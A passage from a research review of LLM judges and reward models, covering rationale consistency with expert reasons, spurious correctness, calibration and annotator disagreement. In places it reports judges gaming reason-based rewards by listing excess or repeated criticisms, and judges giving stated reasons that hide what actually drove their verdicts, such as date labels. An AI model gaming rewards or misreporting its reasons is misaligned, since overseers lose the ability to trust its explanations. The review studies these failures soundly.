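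To tell these apart, raters could score the damaged texts on every criterion without seeing the originals. If a text with damaged grammar also received a lower score for vocabulary, despite unchanged vocabulary, that would be a halo effect, and its size would show how much blending to expect from a faithful model. The BESTEP raters named the damaged criterion every time, but this doesn't rule out a halo effect. They saw both versions and knew that exactly one criterion was worse, which is much easier than judging each criterion separately while scoring a single text.

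How an expert arrived at a single score affects what a model trained on it should represent. If the expert formed one overall impression, a model with one direction for quality might represent the expert's actual reason, even if it doesn't separate the rubric's criteria. That might apply to the crowd workers whose summary ratings Haldar and colleagues analysed, but not to the experts in the same dataset or to Cooper, who rated the critique about money and freedom high for centrality and low for strength. The halo effect would not justify a model blending those two ratings, because the model would lose a distinction that Cooper made.

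### Judges and reward models after training

No published study seems to probe or steer the same judge before and after training on expert scores. LMCA would allow one, since it has ratings for centrality, strength and correctness that were not used to train Qwen. Researchers could fit probes for these criteria on the untrained model, check that they work separately from the overall rating, then apply the same probes to the trained model. If the probes still worked and steering along the same directions changed the score more than before, training would have made the model rely more on criteria it already represented.

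The closest evidence comes from reward models, most of which learned from comparisons instead of scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Skywork outputs a single number, while ArmoRM predicts 19 separate qualities and combines them. Nadaf used pairs of answers that tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, and listed for each quality the ten parts of the network that contributed most to the difference in score. Of all the parts listed for any two qualities, 82% to 100% appeared on both lists in Skywork, compared with 43% to 67% in ArmoRM.

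One would expect that if training on a single number produced a single general assessment. But the two models also differ in how they compute the final score, and Nadaf found that the size of a part's contribution did not predict how much replacing that part's activations changed the score. In one comparison of helpfulness, the late layers contributed most to Skywork's score, but replacing their activations had almost no effect on it, while replacing the first layers' activations had a large effect. This check used only one pair of answers for each quality, but it is still a reason not to treat the overlapping lists as evidence that Skywork assesses helpfulness and correctness in the same way.

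Nadaf also steered both models. Adding a direction for agreement with the user raised Skywork's score more than adding one for verbosity, which raised it more than adding one for helpfulness. ArmoRM's scores changed about a hundredth as much, but their scale is also about a hundred times smaller. We can't tell whether the reward models acquired these sensitivities in reward training or inherited them without the same measurements on the language models they were built from.

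*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) offers a benchmark that compares trained reward models more systematically by probing each one for six kinds of preference. Such a benchmark could also compare a reward model with the language model it came from.

Training can also make useful information harder to find. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied reward models trained on labels from a weaker model. Probes for human preferences did better on models trained with ANCHOR, a method designed to preserve the pretrained model's representations, than on models trained the ordinary way. The advantage was 4.1 percentage points on the dataset used for training and 4.9 and 0.9 points on two others. The probes measured overall preferences, so the result doesn't show which criteria became harder to find.

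Mukherjee and Sitaram compared probes with fine-tuning on the same human labels. They fine-tuned a judge with 24 billion parameters on 3,349 labelled comparisons, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, mostly because it got worse at judging safety. A probe on the judge before fine-tuning reached 75.3%. They used a standard training recipe without optimizing it, and don't claim that probes are generally better. In another comparison, training LoRA adapters raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while probes on the original judges reached 63.4%.

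The adapters evidently did more than a linear probe could with the existing activations. They may have combined information that no single direction captures, or learned shortcuts. They reached 88.1% on LLMBar, but length alone gives 80% there, so we can't tell which from that figure. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that probes had no advantage on two benchmarks where judges scored single answers against a rubric, as the LMCA judge does. Each benchmark had only 80 human scores, but the result suggests that when there is no second answer whose length or position could bias the judge, its score may already reflect most of what a simple probe can find.

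## Comparing a model's stated reasons with the experts' reasons

Many judge models can explain their verdicts in writing, so researchers can ask a model for its reasons instead of looking for them in its activations. They collect experts' verdicts and reasons, have the model list its own reasons for the same items, and match the two lists of reasons. They can then count how often the model reaches the right verdict but misses the experts' reasons for it.

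Most of this work uses comparisons between two answers rather than single scores. The main dataset is HelpSteer3, in which professional annotators chose between two answers to a user's request and explained their choices in writing.

### Matching two lists of reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 break annotators' comments on 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 into "atomic" reasons, each making a single point. They told it to merge duplicates and keep only specific faults that could be confirmed from the answers, so it dropped praise, vague remarks and comments that contradicted each other. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven reasons and checked 93 of the lists of reasons by hand.

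The judge model lists its reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares each expert reason $i$ with each of the judge's reasons $j$ and gives the pair a score $s_{ij}$. The score is 0 if the judge's reason misses the point or is too vague, and 1 if it makes the same point with the same evidence. Each reason can count only once, because otherwise a broad remark like "B follows the instructions better" could match several expert reasons. The total comes from whichever one-to-one matching $\pi$ gives the highest sum:

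$$S=\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency is this total divided by the number of expert reasons $n$, averaged over all $N$ comparisons:

$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Every model has to list the same number of reasons, such as five, so a model can't raise its score by listing dozens.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B. They commented that A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 made three of the experts' four points, missing only the hashtags. o3-mini made none of them. It preferred B for its appealing emoji, its clear label on each option and its heading that says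 "Under 100 Characters", though the heading doesn't show that the advertisements are short enough.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models this way, without training them on the annotators' verdicts. Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. More accurate models generally recovered more of the experts' reasons, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, even though the two were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but recovered far fewer reasons.

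The study calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, but the study's results don't suggest any intent to deceive.

### How often right verdicts have wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. They prompted these two models without training them further. For RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small reward model that its developers had trained on verdicts, the figure was 44.2%. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the annotators' critiques, so it could be flawed for making true but minor points as well as false ones. Correct answers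 with flawed reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems.

The difference arises because a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a judge can easily be right by luck. Suppose a judge finds the experts' reason in 60% of comparisons and guesses at random in the rest. It gets 80% of the verdicts right, and a quarter of those lack the right reason. If a mathematics problem has a thousand possible answers, guessing adds almost no correct ones. A score from 0 to 9 falls between these two cases. A guess seldom hits the exact digit, but a rough impression of quality often comes close, and many reasons can fit the same score.

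In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the share of right verdicts that had wrong reasons "spurious correctness". They compared Qwen3-14B, which they had not trained, with RRM-32B, a reward model that other researchers had trained on verdicts. The two models were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), but spurious correctness was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B.

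The difference mattered when Lai and colleagues used each model as a reward model to train a smaller one. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on independent tests, although its rewards kept rising. Checking the reasons as well as the verdicts gave a better indication of how such training would turn out. Across a handful of reward models, the results correlated at 0.95 with how often the reward model got both right on HelpSteer3, but at only 0.37 with accuracy alone.

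The percentages depend heavily on how researchers match the reasons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues report 12.4%, less than half of the 26.1% in the other study. Their lowest figure, 5.6%, is for Gemini 3 Pro, but that model also merged the annotators' comments into reference reasons and graded every model against them. Its figure may be low because the reference reasons were phrased the way it phrases its own. In a check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed well with human grades. This supports its matching but doesn't remove its advantage in being graded against references it wrote.

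### Rewarding verdicts, or verdicts and reasons

If training on verdicts leads a model to judge the way experts do, its reasons should become more like theirs as its verdicts do. Three studies tested something close to this by training models that write reasons before giving a verdict. All three used reinforcement learning on comparisons, not single-score labels.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3. One version of each received a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. For the other version, the researchers multiplied this reward by a measure of how well the model's reasons matched the experts':

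$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}P_k\,m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$th reason matches one of the $n$ expert reasons and 0 if it doesn't, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. The value is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the model's list. If the experts have four reasons and the model matches three of them in positions 1, 2 and 4, the value is 0.69. If the matches are in positions 3, 4 and 5, it is 0.36.

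Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on a mixture of datasets and rewarded them only when the verdict was right and the reasons matched the reference. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the judge list differences between two answers, mark the material ones, turn those into criteria, and apply them before reaching a verdict. They first trained it on 50,000 machine-written examples of this procedure. Both teams also trained a version that was rewarded for its verdicts alone.

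| | Before | Rewards for verdicts | Rewards for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of reference reasons recovered** | | | |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |
| **Share of right verdicts with wrong reasons** | | | |
| Lai and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
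| Lai and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

Chen and colleagues' "before" figures were measured after the training on machine-written examples. Their reference reasons are also machine-written, although they come from comparisons where the human annotators agreed. Lai and colleagues' figures are for HelpSteer3.

Rewarding only verdicts usually made the reasons worse, though not for Lai and colleagues' smaller model. Rewarding reasons as well improved them, but the gain over the original model was tiny for creative writing, which wasn't in the training data. Rewarding both also improved the verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 86.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences despite distracting style, and 79.1% on JudgeBench, which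 requires difficult reasoning. The version trained on verdicts alone scored 83.6% and 70.0%. The larger judge scored 87.1% and 82.0%, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for its verdict-only version. A model trained with the larger judge as its reward model scored 69.1% on a test of creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

Part of the decline after verdict-only training may be a change in how the judge phrases its reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the share of reasons that praised one answer without mentioning the other rose from 18% to 62%. The expert lists contain only faults, because GPT-5 had removed the praise. "B names the product" and "A never names the product" could express the same observation, but only the second is phrased like an expert reason.

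The decline in *RIGHTDIFF* is harder to explain this way, because the judge has to state what each answer does on every point. But the verdict-only judge listed fewer differences per comparison (2.5 instead of 3.2), which could account for much of the fall in the share it recovered. Its accuracy is better evidence that it was judging differently. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, as one would expect if the judge had started to rely more on style.

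These experiments still don't settle whether training on scores brings a model closer to the experts' reasoning. Verdict-only training barely improved agreement with the annotators. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5% for Lai and colleagues' larger model and from 74.5% to 75.1% for Chen and colleagues' judge. When training hardly moves a model's verdicts towards the experts', we have little reason to expect it to bring their reasoning closer. Training on LMCA, by contrast, roughly halved Qwen's ranking error in its longest run.

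A model can also game a reward that is based on its reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a judge model that learned to list too many criticisms when it was rewarded for how many of the human criticisms it recovered. After the researchers also penalized irrelevant criticisms, the model learned with longer training to repeat the same ones. So closer agreement between the model's criticisms and the experts' is not enough to show that the model evaluates answers as the experts do.

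### Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

A model could also list the experts' reasons but base its verdict on something else. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six models that they prompted but didn't train. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and attached a false statement about its origin to each text. For example, a prompt might date one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the dates without changing the texts, measured how much this affected the model's choices, and checked whether its reasons mentioned the dates.

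| | Shift in choices, factual | Reasons that mention dates, factual | Shift in choices, creative | Reasons that mention dates, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

On creative texts, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text changed by 71 points, and the model never mentioned the dates in its reasons. The models also favoured texts labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model, and almost never gave the label as a reason. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier found the same pattern, with models citing clarity, fluency or completeness instead of the labels.

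The date changes only some of a model's choices, so it needn't appear in every stated reason, but if it never appears, the reasons can't fully explain the choices. The models in these experiments were fairly old, and the prompt asked for the choice before a brief reason. A judge that lists its reasons first, as in the studies of rationale consistency, has more opportunity to use them.

The order in which a model gives its reasons and its verdict does seem to matter. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges and gave each one two paraphrases of the same summary. They told each judge that a language model had written one and an older, simpler program the other, then told it that the labels were the wrong way round. The judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time after this correction. When they first had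 to write notes with quotations from the texts, and could then use only those notes to score and rank the summaries, they changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed a great deal between labels even when the verdict stayed the same. The size of this effect is doubtful. On their scale of distance between explanations, 0 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated, but most of their distances were between 0.75 and 0.81. It is hard to see how two explanations of the same verdict about the same texts could be that far apart. They also give no confidence intervals.

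There is also good evidence that written reasoning affects verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without explaining it first. Chain of thought produced gains in the LMCA experiments, and the accuracy of Chiang and colleagues' judge depended on whose reasoning it read.

Even if a judge model's verdict depends on its reasoning as a whole, some of the reasons it lists may not have contributed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes an experiment that rewarded a judge model only for matching the experts' reasons. The model learned to list those reasons but then gave verdicts that contradicted its own list. Evidently, a model can learn what experts would say about two answers without learning to base its verdict on it.

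### What the experts' lists leave out

The experts' lists of reasons are also an imperfect standard. Annotators usually explain a choice after making it, and nobody can check whether the explanation describes how they made it. Hoffman's results for clinical judges are a reason for caution. Asking for reasons may also change the verdict. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that annotators evaluate answers more carefully when they have to explain themselves, so the reasons they give may differ from the ones behind a quick score.

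Some reference reasons were deliberately written after the verdict to justify it. Two of the three datasets that Lai and colleagues used contain only verdicts, so the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which answer had won and asked it to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to justify the verdict with minor factors such as tone or formatting. When a judge model's reasons match these, they match Gemini's justification of the verdict, which may have little to do with why a person chose that answer.

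Experts also leave out valid reasons, as an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* shows. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. One answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains that this would have been a metaphor. The other says that no source supports the hypnosis story. Three annotators preferred the second answer, and GPT-5 turned their comments into three criticisms of the first:

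- It gives no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark.
- It doesn't directly deny the user's claim.
- Its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant.

In the comments the study presents, one annotator gave only the first of the three reasons on the combined list, and another gave the first and third. GPT-5, as a judge, gave all three. A rationale consistency of 0.4 may therefore be closer to what individual experts would achieve than it sounds. Testing this would require matching each annotator's reasons against a list made from the other annotators' comments.

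Another of GPT-5's reasons as judge was that the first answer had overlooked Douglas Hurd, one of Thatcher's ministers. An annotator had noted Hurd's real first name, but GPT-5 left that remark out as extraneous when it compiled the experts' reasons. The judge therefore got no credit for a reasonable point. This didn't lower its score, because rationale consistency doesn't penalize extra reasons, but a judge whose reasons were all of this kind would score 0.

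Lai and colleagues accept that one verdict can have several valid justifications, but think this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their test. GPT-5's spurious correctness was only 11.7% when it reasoned before answering. This is some evidence that good judges arrive at the same reasons, but those may just be the reasons language models tend to give, since Gemini wrote or merged all the references.

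Grading reasons without an expert list would avoid this problem. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) asks a language model whether a judge's explanation names a specific, substantive difference between the answers, and gives no credit for generic praise or remarks about formatting. This allows for reasons the experts omitted, but it relies on the grader to recognize a good reason. Expert reasons still help, even if they are incomplete. In a test on 49 critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human assessments 73% of the time when it graded the critiques directly, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with those of human critiques.

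### A judge that outputs only a number

The judge trained on LMCA outputs only a digit, so it has no stated reasons to compare with the experts' reasons. Researchers could ask it to list reasons and then give a score, but this is a different process from the forward pass that produced its original rating. The reasons would not explain the original rating if the two scores differed, and they might have played no part in it even if the scores matched.

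Asking Qwen for reasons both before and after training would be more informative. The training rewarded only the digit, not the quality of any explanation. If Qwen nevertheless listed more of the experts' reasons afterwards, the training probably changed something that affects both its scores and its writing. If its reasons stayed the same, we would learn little, because the training could have improved the basis for its scores without affecting what it writes.

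Another approach is to extract reasons from the text that the model scored. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) studies this for models that predict the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Legal experts did not accept the extracted reasons as good explanations. The technique may have misidentified what the model relied on, or the model may have relied on something no lawyer would. The study also tested language models as a substitute for one of the experts. Their agreement with that expert was mostly no better than fair, and the estimate is unreliable because it is based on only 30 documents.

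A simpler option is to use LMCA's separate ratings. Researchers could ask the trained judge for forward-pass ratings of centrality, strength and correctness, and compare them with the experts' ratings. The ratings would be only coarse reasons, but comparing them would require no written explanations and no other model to match them. The two critiques that Cooper rated 0.35 overall would make a good test. A judge that shared Cooper's reasons should rate the critique about money and freedom higher for centrality and the one about approval voting higher for strength, whereas a judge with only a general impression of quality would probably give the two critiques similar ratings on both measures.

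## Whether a model's spread of scores matches experts' doubt and disagreement

The researchers who trained a judge on LMCA didn't check whether the spread of its digit probabilities follows an expert's doubt, disagreement between experts, or only the judge's own errors. Studies of other models have mostly compared the models' uncertainty with their errors or with disagreement, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

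### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the verdicts to which it gives a 70% chance of being right are right 70% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a judge model compares 20 pairs of answers. It is 90% confident in ten verdicts and gets seven right. It is 60% confident in the other ten and gets six right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.10.

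The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right verdict adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The judge in the example has a Brier score of 0.245. With confidences of 70% and 60%, its score would have been 0.225.

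A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If the same judge had stated its overall accuracy, 65%, as its confidence every time, its ECE would have been 0. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) compared four language models on a task about indirect answers to questions. BERT-large looked slightly better calibrated than a version of GPT-Neo with 5 bins (0.291 against 0.295) but worse with 100 bins (0.334 against 0.320).

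If a judge scores on a scale, a researcher can check whether the expert's rating falls within the judge's 80% range about 80% of the time. LMCA's single ratings would be enough for this check. The judge's ranges will probably be too wide even after perfect training, because the bell curve in its training target adds spread. If the ranges did fit, the researcher couldn't tell whether they fit because of the expert's doubt or the judge's mistakes.

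### When experts divide

Researchers usually calculate an ECE or a Brier score by counting each verdict as right or wrong. When raters disagree, researchers often count the majority's choice as right. Suppose all raters prefer answer A in half of the pairs, and 60% prefer A in the other half. The table compares three imaginary models that always choose A.

| Confidence on unanimous pairs | Confidence on divided pairs | ECE against the majority | ECE against one random rater | Average distance from raters' shares |
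|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The third model matches the raters exactly, but it looks worse than the always-certain model when measured against the majority, and no better than the model that always gives 80% when measured against a random rater. Only comparing the models with the raters' shares on each pair shows that the third is the best.

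Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compare models' estimates with human disagreement using two measures. If $p$ is the share of people who say yes and $\hat p$ is the model's estimate of that share, the first measure is the average gap $\lvert p-\hat p\rvert$. The second is the correlation, across items, between the human variance $p(1-p)$ and the model's variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Neither is enough alone. The variances match even when a model estimates 80% and the true share is 20%, so the second measure can miss that the model has the wrong majority. The first measure gives small gaps to a model that always estimates 50% wherever people are closely divided, although its estimates don't distinguish those items from the ones where everybody agrees.

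### Reward models on divisive answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can make that distinction, using two collections of paired answers to users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had a strong preference, in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

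Few of these disagreements looked like carelessness. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, the most common cause was differences in how much detail people wanted, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B on each collection and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers. They trained one version with squared error to predict the annotators' combined HelpSteer2 scores. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when the annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

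Training a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label shrank its score gaps in general, without teaching it which answers divide people. In theory, this training should help, because the score gap that minimizes log loss shrinks as opinion approaches an even split. But the gaps also shrank for pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. On MultiPref, the average probability the model gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% for these pairs.

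Zhang and colleagues then trained models that output a spread. One model gives each answer's score a mean and a standard deviation, and turns the difference between two answers' scores into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong one. These fixed cut-offs set a scale for the spreads, which plain comparisons leave undetermined. If answer A's mean is 1 higher than answer B's and the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 31% of people will strongly prefer A and 0.6% will strongly prefer B. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 43% and 20%.

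Another model gives a probability to each score from 1 to 5 and learns from the distribution of the annotators' scores. It rates an answer as divisive if it gives substantial probability to both 1 and 5. For models that don't predict a spread of scores, the researchers treated a small gap between two answers' scores as the sign of disagreement. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting annotators' preferences and its AUROC for distinguishing pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

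| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Scores with squared error, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 48.1% |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Mean and spread, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
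| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 64.8% |

The HelpSteer2 results are what one would expect from the algebra of the two losses. A model trained on all the scores with squared error couldn't identify the pairs people disagreed on, while a model trained on the distribution of scores could to some extent. The second model's AUROC was a modest 64.8%, even though it learned from several people's scores.

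Zhang and colleagues also used this last model to look for divisive requests in WildBench, a test that uses a judge model. Among the 50 requests it ranked most divisive, they found 21 where the dispute was whether to comply at all and 8 that were too vague to have one right answer. When the dispute was about whether to comply, WildBench's judge always preferred the answer that complied.

Judge models that only receive a prompt have a similar problem. One judge was allowed to declare a tie, but it still picked a winner in 76.0% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators were strongly divided, compared with 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed on a winner.

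Fang and colleagues' later variance-aware reward models instead use anchors to set the scale of the spread in scores, but this doesn't establish whether the spread rises and falls with human disagreement.

### Spreads learned from majority votes

A model's spread of scores might match annotators' disagreement even if its training labels don't record any. Falk and Lapesa (2025) tested this in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, using tweets, Reddit posts and short arguments that annotators had labelled for the moral concerns or values expressed in the text. They trained RoBERTa, a small encoder, either on the majority's labels or on the share of annotators who chose each label. For the majority version, they averaged the probabilities from five separately trained copies.

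They then compared the entropy of the model's probabilities with the entropy of the annotators' labels. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and highest when it is divided evenly among the answers.

| Correlation with human entropy | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Trained on annotators' shares | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

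The models trained on majority votes were given no record of how much annotators disagreed, but their uncertainty still partly matched that disagreement. For tweets, it matched almost as well as the uncertainty of the models trained on vote shares. This doesn't show that pretraining supplied the information, because the models could have learned it from the labels. When annotators are closely divided about a kind of text, the majority can easily go one way for one example and the other way for the next, so similar texts get different labels and a model can learn to be uncertain about them. One consistent expert wouldn't produce this variation, so the result may not carry over to a judge trained on Cooper's ratings.

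Some of the correlation may also come from text difficulty, since people disagreed more about long or complex texts. For the arguments, linguistic features such as complexity and emotional tone explained about 3% of the variation in human disagreement and 5% to 16% of the variation in the models' uncertainty. A model that was more uncertain about complicated texts would match some human disagreement without detecting what people disagreed about.

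However, training on shares made the models too uncertain about Reddit posts on which annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's labels separately uses a loss that rewards the right distribution, but that doesn't guarantee the model will learn it. Falk and Lapesa trained Flan-T5, a model that writes its answers, this way and then sampled 30 answers per text to estimate its spread. The correlations with human entropy were only 0.14, 0.07 and 0.00.

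### Asking a model how people would divide

Researchers can ask a model what share of people would give each answer, instead of reading the spread from its probabilities. Ni and colleagues did this for hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the preferences in HelpSteer2. They showed the models the annotators' guidelines and told them to consider why people might disagree.

The researchers compared two families of models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. They tested the first family, which was trained on human preferences, with and without a chain of thought. The second consisted of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, and smaller models derived from it. None of these models was trained on the annotators' labels. For comparison, the researchers trained two small encoders to predict the share of annotators who gave each label, using a squared-error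 loss.

The tests for each task used a random sample of 1,000 items and a set of 200 "divided" items, where the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators. The table shows results averaged over model sizes and the five tasks, for prompts without examples.

| | Correlation of variances, random items | Average gap, random items | Average gap, divided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained, no reasoning | 0.22 | 25 points | 26 points |
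| Preference-trained, chain of thought | 0.24 | 24 points | 21 points |
| Trained on checkable answers | 0.24 | 23 points | 25 points |
| DeBERTa, trained on annotators' shares | 0.35 | 18 points | 18 points |

On items where raters disagreed, the models trained on checkable answers beat their preference-trained counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped preference-trained models in 70% of comparisons on the same items, and in 64% when measured by the correlation of variances. Longer reasoning rarely made a significant difference for the DeepSeek models.

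Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its preference-trained counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model's reasoning considered people with different backgrounds. This could explain why training on checkable answers slightly reduced the gap on random items, where most people agree, and increased it on items where people are divided.

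The harm is easy to overstate, though. Without examples in the prompt, the models trained on checkable answers had slightly smaller gaps on divided items than preference-trained models that didn't reason. On random items, their variances correlated with human variances about as well as the other models' did. The model families also differ in more than one part of their training, and the smaller DeepSeek models learned from R1's written reasoning instead of through the same reinforcement learning.

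On the divided items, the share of annotators who said yes was always between a third and two thirds, so a model that answered 50% every time would be off by at most 17 points. Every group of prompted models was off by more than that on average. Their answers were too decisive, but a smaller error on these items wouldn't prove that a model had detected the disagreement, since always answering 50% would also produce one.

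On HelpSteer2, ModernBERT, one of the small encoders, had a gap of only 9 points on divided items, compared with 20 for the preference-trained models with a chain of thought. But its variance barely correlated with the human variance on random items (0.003), and it predicted the majority poorly. It had probably learned to answer close to 50% for everything. On hate speech and emotions, the encoders' variance did correlate with the human variance, so they seem to have learned something from training about which texts divide people.

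### Using all of the judge's probabilities

A judge's digit probabilities contain information that its most likely digit leaves out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example in which a judge's most likely score for each of two stories is 5 out of 5, but the probability-weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the judge favours one of them. Across four judges prompted without further training, the average predicted human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

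The average score's advantage over the most likely score came mostly from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 9 without a chain of thought, the most likely scores were tied in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the averages were 72% accurate on those pairs. Taking the spread into account sometimes helped slightly more. For Llama 3.1 8B, lowering an answer's average when the judge gave some probability to much lower scores raised accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9%.

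These results show that the probabilities carry information about quality, but they don't show that the probabilities spread out more when people disagree. A comparison on MT-Bench tests this more directly, because several people had voted on many of its pairs of responses. Wang and colleagues converted the judge's two score distributions for each pair into a strength of preference and measured its squared distance from the average vote. For GPT-4o without a chain of thought, the distance was 0.145 using the most likely scores and 0.097 using a method that compared average scores and weakened the preference when the spread was wide. But a judge could also get closer to the average vote by expressing weaker preferences on the pairs it gets wrong, even if people agreed on those pairs.

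Chain of thought made the spread much narrower. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039. This seems to conflict with the finding that a chain of thought helped models predict disagreement, but the two studies measured different things. If $s$ is the score and $r$ is the reasoning that the judge writes, the total variance has two parts:

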